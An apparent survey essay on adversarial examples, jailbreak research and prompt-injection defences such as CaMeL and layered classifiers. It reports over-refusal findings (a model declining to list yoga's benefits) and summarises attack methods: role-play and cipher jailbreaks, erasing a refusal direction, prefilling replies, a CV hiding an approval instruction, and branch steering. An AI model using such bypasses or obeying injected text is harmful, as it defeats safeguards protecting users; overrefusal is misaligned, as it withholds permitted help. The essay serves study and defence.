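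The improvement required much more data and computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and Wang and colleagues added as many as 50 million images made by an image generator. Adversarial training also multiplies the computation. If finding a damaging change takes ten steps, each update to the network needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy would level off at around 90% no matter how much data and computation researchers added, and that even getting well past their own result this way was impractical.

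Robust networks usually do worse on ordinary pictures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of about 5% for a small adversarially trained network under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

A fixed set of attacks can make an unusual defence look stronger than it is, and Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. But this is less of a worry for adversarial training, which does not hide the gradient. The field has advanced on this narrow problem by both tests set out at the beginning. Newer networks make fewer errors under comparable or harsher testing, and the 2017 defence withstood attacks that others designed a year later with full knowledge of it. Still, Rando and colleagues call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved, which is fair given that the best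 networks mislabel about a quarter of the pictures.

### Competing explanations

Schwinn and colleagues largely blame weak evaluation. They argue that researchers pursued higher benchmark figures without testing them rigorously, so later work had no solid results to build on. The strongest evidence is that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences using existing techniques, which means the defences' developers could have found the same failures before publication. But better testing would only have revealed sooner that the defences did not work. Weak evaluation can't explain why adversarial training, which passed rigorous tests from the start, began at 46% and improved so slowly.

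Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exist because pictures contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right label. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns, and an attacker can change them without changing anything a person would notice.

In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered training pictures so that a network mistook each one for a randomly chosen category. A picture that still looked like a dog might register as a cat. They then relabelled every picture with the network's mistaken answer and trained a new network on the result. Although the labels were nonsense to a person, the new network correctly labelled about 63% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The invisible changes must have carried real information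 about the categories.

This explanation would also account for why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on different pictures can learn the same invisible patterns. It would explain why robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, since they have to ignore some useful patterns. But it is probably incomplete. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents a mathematical argument about a kind of network commonly used for images. If most of these networks are vulnerable, as its title states, the cause lies partly in how they are built, not only in the patterns they learn.

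Gilmer and colleagues questioned the problem itself in 2018. People care about whether a picture still shows the same thing, and a limit on brightness changes captures that poorly. Bartoldson and colleagues later found some support for this by showing people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people's scores would also level off at around 90%, because some changes within the limit had altered what the picture appeared to show. A perfect score on the standard test is therefore not desirable. This mismatch doesn't explain why the defences failed, since they missed a target that was mathematically exact, but it does explain why reaching that target would not have been enough. Rando and colleagues expect the difficulty to be worse for language models, where researchers have not agreed on any such limit.

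Gilmer and colleagues also found no convincing real case in which an attacker's change had to be invisible. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The criminals in Biggio and colleagues' example were realistic attackers, but they needed a file that still worked, not one that looked unchanged. A lack of attackers who need invisible changes would help explain why few companies have had reason to accept a less accurate network in exchange for robustness. It doesn't explain the technical difficulty well, since researchers worked on the problem for years anyway. Processor makers patched Spectre despite little evidence of criminal use, but they were defending products against exploits that worked on them, whereas most papers on adversarial examples reported attacks on research networks that nobody depended on.

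## Jailbreak research: what the published attacks have and have not explained

Jailbreaks, unlike most adversarial examples, began as attacks on a product that people used. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were soon sharing ways around its rules on social media. Researchers have since published many more attacks than explanations.

### The size of the catalogue

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 papers on jailbreaks from the two years after ChatGPT's release, but only 39 on prompt injection. Most of these papers came from four curated reading lists, so the real totals are higher. Nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, appeared in the same two years.

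In a more recent search, which ran to August 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted attacks instead of papers. Their paper, *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, began with 271 candidate studies of attacks and 88 of defences. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they had 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. The attacks are distinct methods, but many may exploit the same flaw.

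The attacks fall into a few broad families, which overlap:

- The user places a forbidden request in a story, a role or some other misleading context.
- The user disguises the request, for example in a code or an unusual format.
- The user spreads the request over several messages.
- A program, often another AI model, tries and refines many versions of a request.
- Someone with a copy of the model retrains or edits it.
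- The attacker targets the memory, tools or plans of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and sorted them by how they package the request. Eleven used a misleading context and another 11 used a disguise, together almost three-quarters of the collection. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested 17 attacks and found no defence that stopped them all.

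### Conflicting goals and narrow safety training

Developers train a chatbot first to predict text from an enormous collection, then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two problems with this process.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, applies when a user writes a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The model's training in prediction and instruction-following then outweighs its safety training. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the rest of the training. A model may understand a request in an unusual form and answer it because it never learned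 to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues designed new attacks around these two ideas and tested 30 methods, old and new, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main test used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' safety testing. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude none. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. The best attacks did about as well on 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed the attacks.

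"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" also tested control versions of two attacks, which kept each attack's structure but replaced the part meant to create a conflict between the model's objectives. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. This is good evidence that competing objectives explain at least some jailbreaks.

The two ideas therefore helped researchers find attacks that nobody had published. Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would have new weaknesses, because they would gain abilities that safety training did not cover. For example, one kind of disguised request already succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% of the time on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not read it.

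Later results only partly fit the forecast. Fang and colleagues found that requests rewritten as code or formal notation succeeded 65% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, perhaps because the model handles structured input so well. The same kind of rewriting succeeded only 2% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model. Mismatched generalisation suggests where to look for attacks, but it doesn't predict which unusual inputs will get past which model.

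Cataloguing jailbreaks has not led to a lasting defence either. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and role-play attacks almost never worked on it. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so it had probably learned to recognise the attack's format instead of the harm. Other kinds of attack still worked, so this was repeated patching, done through training instead of code.

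Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to introduce human values in the first stage of training, an approach that *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) explores. Other researchers have used the two failure modes mainly to classify attacks or design new ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, starts from the hypothesis that attacks a model resists separately may succeed in combination. Nobody has removed either failure mode from a model, so we don't know how many attacks that would prevent. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for particular failures as "insufficiently understood".

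### A direction inside the model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it updates in many steps. The researchers compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave them a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

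"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) describes a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal in each of 13 openly available chat models. Erasing the pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the pattern added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

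The discovery led directly to a new attack, in which someone edits their copy of a model so that the pattern never appears. Three edited models from the Qwen family answered 78% to 84% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Arditi and colleagues also found signs that an older attack, which adds a machine-generated string to the request, works partly by suppressing the same pattern. One mechanism could therefore explain two attacks that look very different.

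Turning the finding into a defence has been harder. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, so a developer cannot make a model safer simply by strengthening a refusal direction.

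*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a more promising result from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that models have separate internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal without removing the harm signal. A monitor might therefore detect a harmful request even when the model is about to answer it. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers once hoped to detect adversarial images from a network's internal activity in a similar way, but later attacks defeated those detectors.

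### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, came closest to finding one cause for several kinds of attack. They compared models before and after safety training and found that the two versions differed mainly in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests.

In a test by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, began its reply to 96% of harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. These openings account for much of the model's safety. The version of Llama without safety training gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal for it to continue.

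A little probability shows why this is a weakness. A model chooses each token in light of the ones before it, so:

> P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful reply close to zero by reducing only the probability of its first token. If the probability of the rest of the reply, given that token, is still close to 1, anything that gets the model past the first token will probably produce the whole harmful reply.

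Some attacks supply the start of the reply. Others search for an input that makes a compliant start more likely, or sample many replies until one starts differently. The same weakness helps explain why attackers can undo safety training so easily. Six small steps of further training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama from 1.5% to 88%.

Qi and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training the model on replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then turn into refusals. Where the table gives two figures, each is for a different set of requests.

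| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the reply | 42–57%, depending on its length | 3–5% |
| Adding a machine-generated string to the request | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
| Sampling replies under varied settings | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

One change weakened three kinds of attack, with little loss of usefulness. This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a classification can give, but none of the attacks was adaptive.

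Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer harmful openings. With openings of 500 tokens, a model with the deeper training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The ordinary version refused about 1% at most, so the training had helped, but the researchers concluded that it "merely pushes the failure point deeper".

Their own defence checks the model's internal signals at intervals while it writes. In their tests, it refused nearly every request, however long the harmful opening, and cut the success rate of several other attacks from over 50% to below 3%. However, many defences against adversarial examples looked this strong in their developers' tests until somebody else attacked them.

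Qi and colleagues also proposed a defence for companies that let customers retrain their models. Limiting how much retraining could change the first few tokens of a model's responses cut one retraining attack's success rate from 89% to 5%. The defence can't protect a downloaded model, because people can retrain it without the limit.

The weakness remained in 2026, when *Beyond Safe Data* called deep safety training "an open challenge". *ShallowDefend* (2026) had the model make an explicit safety decision near the start of its reply, rather than trying to spread the safety training over the whole reply.

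### No definition of harm and no limit on the attacker

These three explanations describe how refusal fails, but they do not define what a model must never produce. Rando and colleagues argue in their position paper that this missing definition is one reason jailbreaks are harder to study than adversarial examples.

Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is harder than judging whether an image classifier was fooled, because a picture of a cat has a correct label, but no formal test can determine whether a text is harmful. People can find it hard to judge too, since somebody who doesn't know how to build a bomb will struggle to tell whether a chatbot's instructions would work. Some apparent successes are also trivial. A user who types a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

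Researchers have not agreed on any limit for the attacker either. For images, the task itself implied a limit, because replacing a cat with a dog also changes the correct answer. A chatbot should not give a harmful reply whatever the user types, so there is no obvious reason to exclude any input. Jailbreak researchers therefore have no standard limit like the 8-level one on brightness changes, which allowed direct comparisons between image defences.

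Finding the strongest attack is also harder for language models than for image models, because a program can't change a word by a small amount the way it can change a pixel's brightness. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find many of the best attacks, so a defence that withstands every automated attack may fail against a skilled person. They also see little hope of a mathematical guarantee while both the harm and the attacker are undefined.

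Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial attacks on image classifiers, because some chatbot outputs are forbidden in every context. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, so its developers cannot ban the answer. A chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives. That rule has the right form for a security property, and developers could in principle block the instructions without knowing which attack the user had tried.

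Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is a strong objection to a broad ban on harmful advice, but a somewhat weaker one to a ban limited to a short list of very dangerous subjects, where a developer may be willing to block some harmless replies too.

Another view is that the field looks less successful only because it has moved from a toy problem to a real one. Most researchers chose to study attackers without artificial limits, such as having to add a fixed number of words. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised work on adversarial examples for relying on such limits, so it would be odd to treat their absence purely as a step backwards.

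Rando and colleagues see a place for both demonstrations on real products and research meant to improve scientific understanding, but they want each paper's purpose to be clear. They think a demonstration can be valuable without an exact definition of harm if the danger is obvious, but that scientific research should use narrower problems on which others can measure progress.

### What counts as a success

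Without a definition of harm, the attack success rate depends heavily on who or what judges the replies. Early studies often searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. Souly and colleagues, who introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024, criticised evaluations that count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Under such scoring, a confused or useless answer raises the success rate.

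The labels that Wei and colleagues assigned by hand show how much a reported success rate can depend on what counts as success. When they disguised requests in one code, Claude v1.3 gave a relevant answer to 3% and refused 6%. The other 91% were unclear because Claude misunderstood the request or replied off topic. A judge that counted everything except refusals as a success would have reported a rate of 94% instead of 3%. Even the stricter labels did not measure whether an answer was accurate or useful to a criminal.

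Many studies now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that these judges are less reliable than people and that attackers may be able to fool them. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can also score nearly perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful replies as the filter.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the requests and settings used to test it. Qi and colleagues found that the same kind of attack on the same model succeeded 37% of the time with one set of requests and 66% with another. Arditi and colleagues found that an edited Llama model answered 23% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 80% without it.

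To make attacks comparable, Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from zero to 94%, averaging about 30%. The average is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can pick the best method.

A judge that checks only the final reply can also miss earlier harm. In tests with two small models, Mia and colleagues found that an agent could give a safe final reply after unsafe steps in its planning, memory or use of tools.

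Closed systems make results hard to check. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models unannounced and may surround them with filters that outsiders cannot see. If an attack stops working, researchers may not know which part of the system changed. Public code can also be hard to use, and Chu and colleagues found that only 39% of the code repositories for safety benchmarks ran without modification.

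Fang and colleagues got more encouraging results. When they used the same model, requests, judge and procedure as the original papers, their success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 0.26 percentage points. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but the small gap still suggests that researchers can repeat many results while the original model remains available.

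### The case against another jailbreak paper

In a separate 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando, the position paper's lead author, complained that jailbreak research had become like an ImageNet competition, with researchers pursuing slightly higher scores. He argued that a new attack should reveal a new vulnerability, not exploit a known one slightly better. Another fictional scenario or cipher would not qualify, nor would a small change that gets past a patch, since researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying flaw in place. As evidence, he noted that researchers still test defences with the original version of one well-known automated attack instead of its marginally better successors.

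Rando pointed to the history of buffer overflows after the "Smashing the stack" guide as a good source of lessons. That history partly supports him, since the most useful exploits defeated a whole type of defence. But the long run of papers on code reuse shows that memory-safety researchers also had the habit he criticises.

Some variants are also more useful than his argument suggests, because they can keep a test set current even if they explain nothing new. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried one popular role-play attack on GPT-4, and it succeeded on 75% of the main test requests. Fang and colleagues found that the same attack never worked on GPT-5.1, although another attack in their collection succeeded 94% of the time. Anyone who tested GPT-5.1 with only the older attack would have thought the model much safer than it was.

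Rando reports that some colleagues responded to his essay by saying that researchers are poor judges of their own work and that reviewers should share the responsibility. Others argued that incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks the same people could often achieve more by working on other problems.

Another reply was that AI systems are getting harder to jailbreak. Rando accepts this but attributes most of the improvement to closed commercial systems with many components, not to a better understanding of the flaw. The position paper adds that protection against typical attacks has improved much more than protection against the strongest ones. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve defences they tested.

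Several layers of defence may be enough, even without a guarantee, if they make successful attacks rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have clearly protected users, but they object that complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly. A rare failure matters little if the result is an offensive joke, but they expect rare failures to matter more as models become able to help someone do serious damage.

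## Prompt injection: building the boundary outside the model

Attackers often use prompt injection to make a model take an action, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and ordinary software can check an action before it happens. Developers may therefore be able to block the action even if they can't stop the model from following the injected instructions. A jailbreak's harm, by contrast, lies in the text the model writes, which is hard to judge.

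### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model does so. The flaw resembles SQL injection because the recruiter's software puts the applicant's text next to its own instructions.

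He thinks the resemblance is dangerous because it suggests the same remedy will work. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so the recruiter's instructions and the CV go through the same calculation. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, put markers around outside text or scan it for suspicious phrases. In his view, they are trying to add a distinction the technology lacks, so these measures can make attacks harder but not impossible.

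Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if an attacker can trick it into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. For example, a stranger who can't open your mailbox can email instructions to an assistant that can. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C believes nobody can repair this flaw in language models, which he calls "inherently confusable." He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable.

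This argument is convincing about the model, but a system built around a confusable model can still have firm limits. David C himself recommends safeguards in ordinary software. He likes a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. He also cites CaMeL, a design that makes a similar idea precise.

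### How CaMeL handles an email to Bob

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL. Debenedetti's colleagues on the paper included Christoph Kern, who had promoted the strict database interface at Google, and Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many defences against adversarial examples. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work and can call tools (functions that take actions such as sending email), but it never receives outside text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which can't call tools.

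Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the newer design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, which looks roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", email)
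send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

Suppose an attacker wrote the latest email and hid a false address for Bob in it, along with an instruction to forward the whole mailbox.

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, before the assistant opens the email. The program has no step that forwards the mailbox, and the hidden instruction can't add one.
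2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, and the attacker may fool it completely. But it can only return a value in the form of an email address, so it returns the false one.
4. The interpreter stores the false address with a label showing that it came from the email. The privileged model never sees it.
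5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. This address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

Willison's earlier design would have prevented the forwarding but would still have sent the reminder to the attacker. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw. It would matter much more if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document.

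Writing the program before reading the email has the same effect as parsing a database command before the values arrive. The labels add a second protection by restricting which values the program may use.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for such labels mathematically and built a similar system, FIDES, at Microsoft. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, while Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may then read a summary of both. If *S* is the set of people who may read some data and *R* is the set of people who would receive a message containing it, the software sends the message only if:

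> R ⊆ S

The rule that every recipient must have permission to read the data is a security property. Under this rule, the assistant may send the summary to Bob, but not to Bob and Dan, because Dan doesn't have permission to read the data.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a set of tests from 2024, simulates an assistant that handles office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, and the attacker's instructions appear in material the assistant reads. Researchers count both the attacks that succeed and the tasks the assistant completes.

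According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's original results showed that it eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers support the security claim but show a much larger loss of usefulness. The table combines results from Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*.

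| Test | System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo (Ma and Schmid) | Undefended agent | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| | CaMeL, adapted | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Banking tasks only (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL, policies off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| | CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |

The exact drop in completed tasks is uncertain. Ma and Schmid compared an adapted version of CaMeL with their own system. The banking suite also has only 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends about 27 percentage points either way. Still, both studies suggest that full enforcement can roughly halve the number of tasks completed.

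The banking results also show how much each part of CaMeL contributes. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a user task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack requires an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program first is normally enough to block it. In the other 47, the program already contains the actions the attacker needs, and only the policies can reliably block the attack.

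There was one strange exception, in which an attack succeeded with the policies off. The user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with an option for every tool. Whoever controlled the file could then choose among the tools.

Other designs seem to lose less usefulness. In Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw, a gateway keeps sensitive data from the model and gives it a reference number and a short summary instead. Separate software carries out an action only if it exactly matches a request approved under the policy. In its developers' own tests, SecureClaw let through four of the 629 attacks and completed 60.8% of the harmless tasks. The model can revise its plan as it works, which probably makes the system more useful, but it also reads summaries of outside material, so an injection may still influence it.

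AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming too easy to resist for the benchmark to distinguish a secure system from a lucky one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version of AgentDojo without any added defence. They warn against reading this as general robustness, because attackers in a large public competition had succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks is better evidence of security because its protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction.

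### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL controls where information goes but doesn't check whether it is true. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. An attacker who can add a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another step, but can alter the schedule the boss receives. Similarly, a hostile email could distort a summary of the user's inbox without breaking any rule about who may read the summary.

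Some tasks also can't be planned without reading the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not data-independent, because the required actions depend on what is in the list. A CaMeL program can branch to handle different cases, but only those that the privileged model included in advance.

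The difficulty is clearest in one of the banking tasks, where the user asks the assistant to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file with a demand for money. Because the user asked for whatever payment the file described, information flows the same way for the fraud as for a genuine bill. A policy that blocks payments based on files stops the fraud but also makes the task impossible.

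Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that can make exceptions by marking certain information as trustworthy for a particular purpose before it reads any real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL completed with policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both versions of the fraudulent payment. The same problem had appeared in CaMeL's original evaluation, where Debenedetti and colleagues placed it outside the threats they were trying to stop.

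The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which it doesn't. If a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, leaving the variable unchanged also reveals something about the secret. CaMeL may still treat that variable as public. Garby and colleagues' own interpreter has computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of error.

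Somebody must also write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden and said that CaMeL had not solved prompt injection. Asking users to approve doubtful actions would recover some of the blocked tasks, but Willison worries that users who are constantly asked will start approving everything.

### Six designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably secure with current language models, so they ask which useful agents developers can build safely. They propose six patterns for limiting an agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

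| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading anything | Change the details of those actions, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
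| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the text for a privileged one | Change the values it returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change values that no policy blocks |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the wording of the reply |

How much these restrictions limit an agent depends on its job. With map-reduce, an assistant looking for invoices could have a separate model answer yes or no for each file. At worst, a malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by supplying a fake one. An email assistant would lose little by planning its actions before reading any messages, since strangers' messages should rarely determine what it does. An agent that answers questions from a database would lose more, because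 it could no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needed another.

### Screens and teams of agents

Researchers tested CaMeL in two harder settings in 2026, both with benchmarks, not commercial products.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan ahead for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. The programs it wrote called tools about 41 times on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo.

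The protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance in the headline result, which counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 57% within five attempts but only 28% on the first.

Policies are also harder to write for agents that act through a screen. Software can check the recipient of a `send_email` call, but a click at a certain position might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website, an attack they call branch steering. The agent's program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker only had to misdirect that step. The extra checks the researchers tried did not reliably prevent the attack.

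The other setting was a team of agents that give one another tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An instruction hidden in the database caused the team to also email the applicants' details to an outsider. The messaging agent trusted everything in the coordinating agent's request, including the summary pasted into it. In second-order SQL injection, a program similarly pastes a stored name into a new command.

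The new method also resembles the remedy for SQL injection. Each agent sends its instruction and its data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, averaged across five models. The rate fell to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and no attacks succeeded with the new method.

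None of these tests used data policies, yet putting CaMeL on each agent still lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The new method lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points and the new method by less than one more. Most failures occurred because the agents had committed to a program before seeing the data, so better planning by newer models may reduce these losses further.

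### Rules about actions and rules about answers

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a check of the whole program before it runs. One of their rules, put into words, is:

> On every path through the program, if it sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data.

Their software can also check rules about a whole task, such as a rule that a security team's agent must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. These rules concern who receives what, where a value came from and the order of actions. An interpreter can record all of this without understanding the text.

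"This data must not reach that recipient" is a rule of the same kind, but "this answer must not help anyone do harm" is not, because harm depends on what the answer means and, as Rando and colleagues noted, has no formal definition. Labels don't help enforce the second rule because the recipient is the user, who is supposed to receive the answer, and the dangerous knowledge may come from the model itself instead of a file with restricted readers. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

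The two kinds of rule don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of attack. A rule against opening another customer's records governs an action, so a shop can enforce it on its chatbot whatever a hostile user types. But a prompt injection that makes a summary misleading affects content, and CaMeL can't prevent it. David C's pessimism is therefore justified about what a model writes after reading hostile text, but too sweeping about what the surrounding system then does.

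## Filters and training changes that make jailbreaks costlier

No developer can state exactly which answers a chatbot must never give, so there is no structural fix for jailbreaks. Companies instead try to make jailbreaks take more time and money, much as memory mitigations made buffer overflows harder to exploit without removing them. This can protect people if a jailbreak takes more time or money than most attackers have. Companies and governments have begun to measure the hours and dollars required, which vary enormously between models and subjects.

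### What each layer catches

Developers of leading models usually combine several safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026), written before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening its use with classifiers, and detecting abuse afterward. These classifiers are programs, often smaller language models, that score text as harmful or harmless.

| Layer | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
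|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Plain requests for harmful help | Requests in forms the training did not cover |
| Input classifier | Suspicious requests, before the model answers | Requests that hide their purpose |
| Output classifier | Harmful text while the model is writing it | Text that looks harmless without the request |
| Account monitoring | Repeated attempts and projects spread over many conversations | People who succeed quickly or switch accounts |
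| Rapid patching | Jailbreaks that somebody has reported or the company has noticed | Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret |

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the first three layers on Anthropic's Claude. They reused a tenth of the prompts from a programme in which red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, had tried to jailbreak it. Without safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this only to 14%, but an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the red-teamers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.

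Adding layers helps most when they fail on different attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets through when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when they all miss the same attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason the company trains the model's refusals on biological weapons separately from its classifiers.

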